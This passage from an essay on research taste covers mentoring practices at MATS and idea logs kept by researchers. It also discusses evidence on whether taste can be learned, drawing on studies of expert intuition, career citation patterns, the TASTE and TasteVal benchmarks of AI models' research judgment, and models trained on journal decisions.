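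Carlini concluded that it's hard to judge whether an idea is good, but that writing ideas down clearly still helped him. His early entries describe how to solve a problem, which he later considered a mistake, and his later ones focus on which problems are worth solving.

His record is a good example of following Olah's advice to watch what happens to ideas you didn't pursue. But he can't use it to check his calibration, because he didn't write down how likely he thought each idea was to succeed. It also covers only ideas he liked at the time, so he can't count the good ones he dismissed immediately. And if nobody has tried an idea, he doesn't know whether he was right to skip it. A student could learn more from a log like this by adding a probability and a sentence of reasoning to each entry, which would take about a minute.

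Carlini warns that his system may not suit everyone. He works in a young field with plenty of untried ideas, so his difficulty is choosing among them. He also has no lab to pass projects to, and any project he picks takes time away from other work.

### Working with a mentor

Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he takes on about eight new MATS fellows every six months. He pairs them up, gives each pair one project and meets with each pair once a week for an hour and a half. Eight fellows take up about one evening a week, but he said he isn't very good at getting people to move on and had about 16 at the time.

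Writing the code takes most of the hours in a project, and Nanda doesn't have time to do it. Often he doesn't even read it and just hopes it isn't full of bugs. But he can quickly say which result deserves attention or which experiment should come next, which the fellows would struggle to work out alone. So he supplies the taste and prioritisation, and they carry out the work. He also points them to earlier work, looks for flaws in their results and presses them to change direction when a project isn't going anywhere.

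This only works with fellows who can work for a week without much help, and Nanda selects for that. According to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications*, candidates for his early 2026 group first spent 12 to 20 hours on a research task. About 32 of them would enter a five-week online exploration phase, and about eight would go on to 12 weeks of research in Berkeley.

MATS's *Summer 2026* describes another group of streams, in which fellows meet with their mentors weekly and some projects also hold short daily meetings without the mentors. *Applying to MATS* explains that every fellow also has a research manager, who can help when a project stalls or comment on a research plan.

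A fellow who spends each weekly meeting collecting the mentor's decisions could learn little about how to make them. If the fellow wrote down five predictions of those decisions for each meeting, they would have 60 to review after 12 weeks. Most would concern tactical taste, especially if the mentor suggested the project.

### What beginners should do first

Nanda thinks beginners can rely on a mentor's strategic taste at first. He suggests spending no more than a month on the basics of interpretability, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects that take one to five days each.

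Extending a published paper is a safe choice. For example, researchers have found a single direction in some models' internal activity that controls whether those models refuse a request. A beginner can look for the same direction in a newer model and reuse the original data. Looking for a direction that controls something else is harder, because the beginner has to build a new dataset.

After this, Nanda recommends that students do projects of one or two weeks, review each one at the end, and then switch to another unless the project is going very well. This lets them learn from how several projects turn out in the time a single ambitious one would take, and makes it harder to get attached to a bad idea.

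AI agents can now do much of this beginner's work. In *Advice for young researchers*, Togelius (2026) describes giving an agent a research idea and getting back a finished paper. The result is typically solid but badly written and rather boring, and would once have been a respectable first paper for a PhD student. Students can therefore test ideas with far less work than when Olah and Nanda wrote their advice, though they still have to find out whether anyone needed the result.

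Togelius still thinks that people learn research through apprenticeship and that they need to understand more as AI agents do more of the work, because someone has to guide the agents. A beginner who gives an agent a whole project may learn whether the idea worked without getting the hands-on familiarity that Olah thinks taste requires. In 2025, Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people learning to code should use AI only as a tutor when the main benefit of a task is the experience. The same rule would apply to learning research.

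## Can taste be taught, and how would anyone know?

Olah's and Nanda's exercises are based on the assumption that people can learn taste through practice, and can learn it faster with a mentor. Some researchers accept that taste improves with practice but doubt that mentors help much, and a few think mentors make taste worse.

### The dispute

Nanda thinks that talent matters but that researchers mostly learn their taste. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a machine learning researcher, agrees that experience changes taste. But in *Two rules for good research taste* he calls it tacit knowledge, which nobody can effectively pass on to someone without direct experience.

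He took years to learn from his own experience. As a student he was fascinated by Bayesian machine learning, which represents a model's uncertainty with probability distributions. The mathematics was hard, and he expected it to lead him to truths that few others could reach. Once he had mastered the field, he decided it would never work. He felt that the professors and experienced postdocs around him must have known this and hadn't told him.

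Garriga-Alonso still offers some rules, such as distrusting any direction that needs a lot of mathematics and has promise instead of impressive results. It's not clear that this rule would have kept him out of the field he chose. He mentions in a footnote that he entered it because of PILCO, then the only successful algorithm of its kind in reinforcement learning, which worked because it estimated its own uncertainty. So the field did have an impressive result when he joined, though it turned out to be more or less a one-off.

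Garriga-Alonso wishes someone had warned him, but Christian Szegedy thinks he listened to his mentors' warnings too often. Sergey Gorbunov tells students not to listen to advisors or established researchers at all, because those people have their own agendas and graduate school is the one place where students can fail as often as they need to. He adds that students could use this advice as a reason to ignore it.

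Olah's reply to Szegedy warned about survivorship bias and added that researchers differ in maturity. He suspects that many PhD students would find it very hard to set their own agenda from the start, while others would thrive. If he's right, the same advice could help one student and hold back another, and Szegedy's experience would be a poor guide for a beginner.

Most of the evidence on both sides is personal experience. Olah thinks that his taste has improved, and that exercises like his own have helped him and, occasionally, people he mentored. But he had no comparison group, and researchers would probably feel that their taste had improved anyway as they got older, read more and ran more experiments.

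### When to trust an intuition

Psychologists have studied a similar question in other professions. Daniel Kahneman studied errors in human judgment, and Gary Klein studied how experienced fire commanders make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they examined why their opinions of experts differed so much and agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the person must have had enough chances to learn those cues. Luck can still play a large part in such an environment. In poker, for example, good players lose many hands, but the odds for any given cards stay the same.

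Alignment research meets both conditions for some decisions. A researcher who runs an experiment every week will repeatedly see the same mistakes, such as a missing comparison or a test set too similar to the training data, and these mistakes will cause the same problems next year.

At three finished projects a year, a researcher doesn't get enough chances to learn which cues mark a fruitful problem, and it's uncertain whether there are regular cues to learn. AI models change quickly, so a sign that a direction was promising in 2023 may mean nothing by 2026. Work on sparse autoencoders had a clear goal, a clear approach and striking early results, but it still disappointed many of the people who did it. There may be more general regularities, such as simple methods often beating complicated ones, but checking many of them would take a long career.

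Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is not a reliable sign that an intuition is correct. A senior researcher might therefore have excellent judgment about experiments and much worse judgment about research agendas, but feel equally sure of both.

### Do scientists improve over a career?

If researchers learn taste by doing projects, their later projects should be better on average. Roberta Sinatra, Dashun Wang and colleagues tested something close to this in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016). They found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be the first they publish, the last or any in between. In their model, a paper's citations depend on luck multiplied by Q, the scientist's ability to turn ideas into high-impact papers. Q differs a lot between scientists but stays about the same throughout a career.

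This counts against the idea that taste improves with experience. If someone's choice of problems kept improving, their Q should rise and their best paper should usually come late.

But Q reflects technique, funding, colleagues and reputation as well as taste, and a gain in one could offset a loss in another, for example if a professor chooses better problems but has less time to work on them. The scientists could also have done most of their learning before they published much.

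Citations are also a weak measure of taste. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) point out that citations build up over years and depend on the prestige of the journal and the author's network. A paper that starts a research fad can collect many citations even if its method later fails, while an alignment paper that persuades one company to fix a dangerous flaw might collect very few.

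Even if Q measured taste perfectly, the result would have two possible explanations. Taste could be fixed, or an ordinary career could provide too little feedback to improve it. Olah and Nanda believe the second, which is why they recommend extra practice. Sinatra and colleagues studied ordinary careers, so we can't infer from their result whether a student who logs hundreds of predictions would do better.

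### How often do researchers agree?

A mentor's ratings are useful only if they carry some information about which ideas are good. The TASTE benchmark provides indirect evidence about whether they do. Baig and colleagues had ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, score 135 research proposals from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, basing them on real ones from an Anthropic fellowship.

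Four researchers scored each proposal alone, spending about six minutes on each. They then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two people in the other pair, so people who had just persuaded each other didn't count as agreeing.

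| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The researchers' first opinions agreed barely more often than the 50% expected by chance. Discussion didn't increase agreement overall. Agreement was clearly above chance only for judgments that researchers felt strongly confident about after a discussion. That 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons, so the rise from 59% could easily be noise.

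The benchmark uses a filtered set of 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time. This is an estimate because often no other researcher had scored both proposals. For the 50 pairs where one had, agreement was 83%. These figures describe clear cases, and a student's choice between two reasonable projects is usually less clear.

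Research on peer review gives little reason to expect that more senior researchers would agree with each other more. Gong and colleagues cite studies showing that reviewers agree only slightly more than they would by chance, and that neither career stage nor editorial experience makes their judgments more reliable.

The recordings of the discussions help explain the disagreements. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Careful reading could fix both problems. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts that experiments could eventually settle, such as how well a technique would generalise. But in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently, and more experience wouldn't necessarily lead them to agree.

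### Agreement is not correctness

Nobody carried out the 135 proposals, so no one knows which were good. Two researchers can agree because they are both right or because they share a prejudice. If each picks the better proposal 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4%, so they will agree 68% of the time. Two researchers who can't tell which proposals are better could also agree 68% of the time if both tend to like fashionable ones.

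First opinions could also be modestly useful even if researchers agree barely more often than chance. If each researcher is right 62% of the time, again with independent mistakes, two researchers will agree only 53% of the time.

### What would a mentor's ratings be worth?

It's possible to work out how accurate a mentor would have to be for Olah's rating exercise to beat waiting for results. Suppose half of a student's ideas are good and half are bad, the mentor calls each one good or bad, and each call is right with probability p, with independent mistakes. The information in one rating, measured in bits, is

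1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A rating that is always right carries 1 bit, and a coin toss carries none.

| Chance that a rating is right (p) | Bits per rating | Bits in 40 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.003 | 0.1 |
| 0.66 | 0.075 | 3.0 |
| 0.68 | 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 0.77 | 0.22 | 8.9 |

A student who finishes three projects in a year and learns without error whether each idea was good gets 3 bits of information. Forty ratings from a mentor, which take about two hours, provide as much only if p, the probability that a rating is correct, is about 0.66 or more. If p is 0.53, the student would need more than 1,100 ratings, or nearly 60 hours of the mentor's time.

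These values of p are assumptions. Three of them match agreement rates from TASTE, but nobody has measured how often a mentor's rating is right. The comparison also favors projects, because it ignores how bugs and bad luck make their outcomes unreliable. If only 80% of project outcomes correctly show whether the idea was good, 40 ratings match three projects once p reaches about 0.58.

The calculation leaves out the mentor's reasons, which could be worth far more than the score because one reason can apply to many ideas.

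The assumption of independent mistakes matters most. Suppose a mentor dislikes every theory-heavy project, including the good ones. Another hundred ratings from that mentor will contain the same bias, so averaging won't remove it, and the student may learn to share it. Garriga-Alonso describes roughly this problem. If he had asked enthusiasts for Bayesian methods to rate Bayesian ideas, he would probably have received many high scores and become more confident in the field. Asking mentors from groups that disagree would help, but only with biases they don't share.

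A mentor who is reliably wrong would be as useful as one who is reliably right, since the student could do the opposite of what the mentor advised. If Szegedy's mentors had really been wrong about most of his ideas, their criticism would have been valuable. But to know that a mentor is reliably wrong, a student would need a record of how the mentor's earlier ratings turned out.

### AI models as another test

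AI models offer another way to study whether taste can be learned, because they learn from training and researchers can give many of them the same test. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments for a given problem. Each of its eight tasks is an open-ended machine learning problem, such as choosing training data. To separate taste from technique, the model being tested only proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a second model, the same in every run, writes the code.

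Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same coding model and had the same limit of 40 hours on one processor. They compared each AI model with the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time, so it would typically need about 17 hours to match what the best expert achieved in 40. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37.

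Models do much worse on TASTE. The best one that Baig and colleagues tested, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time. Most others were near chance, including Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

You'd expect this if taste is learned faster with short feedback loops. TasteVal mostly measures tactical taste, where an experiment gives an answer within hours and a company can train a model on many similar tasks. TASTE is closer to strategic taste, where nobody can grade the answer quickly. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar split in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

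The gap could also exist because the two benchmarks measure success differently. TasteVal uses the results of experiments, while TASTE uses the opinions of researchers who often disagree. A model with better judgment than those researchers could still score low on TASTE.

The models also have far more to work with in TasteVal, where they can run an experiment, learn from it and try again. In TASTE they only read the proposals and choose. Some of their trouble with TASTE seems to come from misunderstanding the instructions, which say not to focus on how well a proposal answers the question that prompted it. Models do so anyway when both proposals answer the same question. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 gets 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answer different questions, which is much closer to the human estimate.

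Another experiment in TasteVal tests the importance of feedback more directly. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score and the scoring method from the models. Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, the drop could be chance. The experiment also tests only the loss of feedback during a task, not how the model acquired its skill.

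In one variant, Opus 5.0 had to keep thinking while its experiments ran. It often wrote down the number it expected before seeing the result, much as Nanda tells students to, and it listed conditions for stopping an experiment early. It was 1.38 times as efficient as in the normal version, but the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so there may have been no improvement. The model also read much more widely in this variant, so any gain may not have come from the predictions.

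Some evidence doesn't fit the split between easy tactics and hard strategy. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models matched the communities in broad directions but fell far behind in concrete approaches. Broad directions may be easy to match, though, since much of next year's research continues this year's. Predicting what a field will do also doesn't show that a model knows what the field should do.

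### Learning from journal decisions

The clearest case of a model learning taste from examples comes from the social sciences. Gong and colleagues reduced published articles to short pitches that contained the research question and the theory but no methods, results or names. They trained small models on thousands of these pitches to predict which of four prestige tiers each article's journal belonged to. On new pitches, the best model in each of eight fields was right between 55.0% and 85.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

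In management research, the team also tested 48 journal editors and editorial board members. The editors' majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, against 59.2% for the best trained model. Large general-purpose models, which had written instructions from experts but no training on the examples, averaged 31.1%. So the small models learned something from thousands of labelled examples that the large ones didn't get from written instructions. This fits Garriga-Alonso's view that taste is hard to put into words, but it suggests that a learner can pick up some of it from other people's decisions without doing any research.

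The models learned which ideas end up in prestigious journals. Prestige is only a rough proxy for quality, and if a field overrates a fashionable theory, any model trained on its decisions will pick up the same bias. The comparison with the editors is also somewhat unfair, because editors normally see a whole paper, and each of these editors rated only eight pitches with no chance to practise.

A person could try the same training. The management models learned from 4,479 pitches. A student who spent five minutes predicting and checking each one would need a little over nine weeks of full-time work, about the length of a MATS fellowship. It would be harder to find several thousand old alignment proposals whose value somebody already knows. Carlini's log has about 60 ideas, and he is still unsure about some of them.
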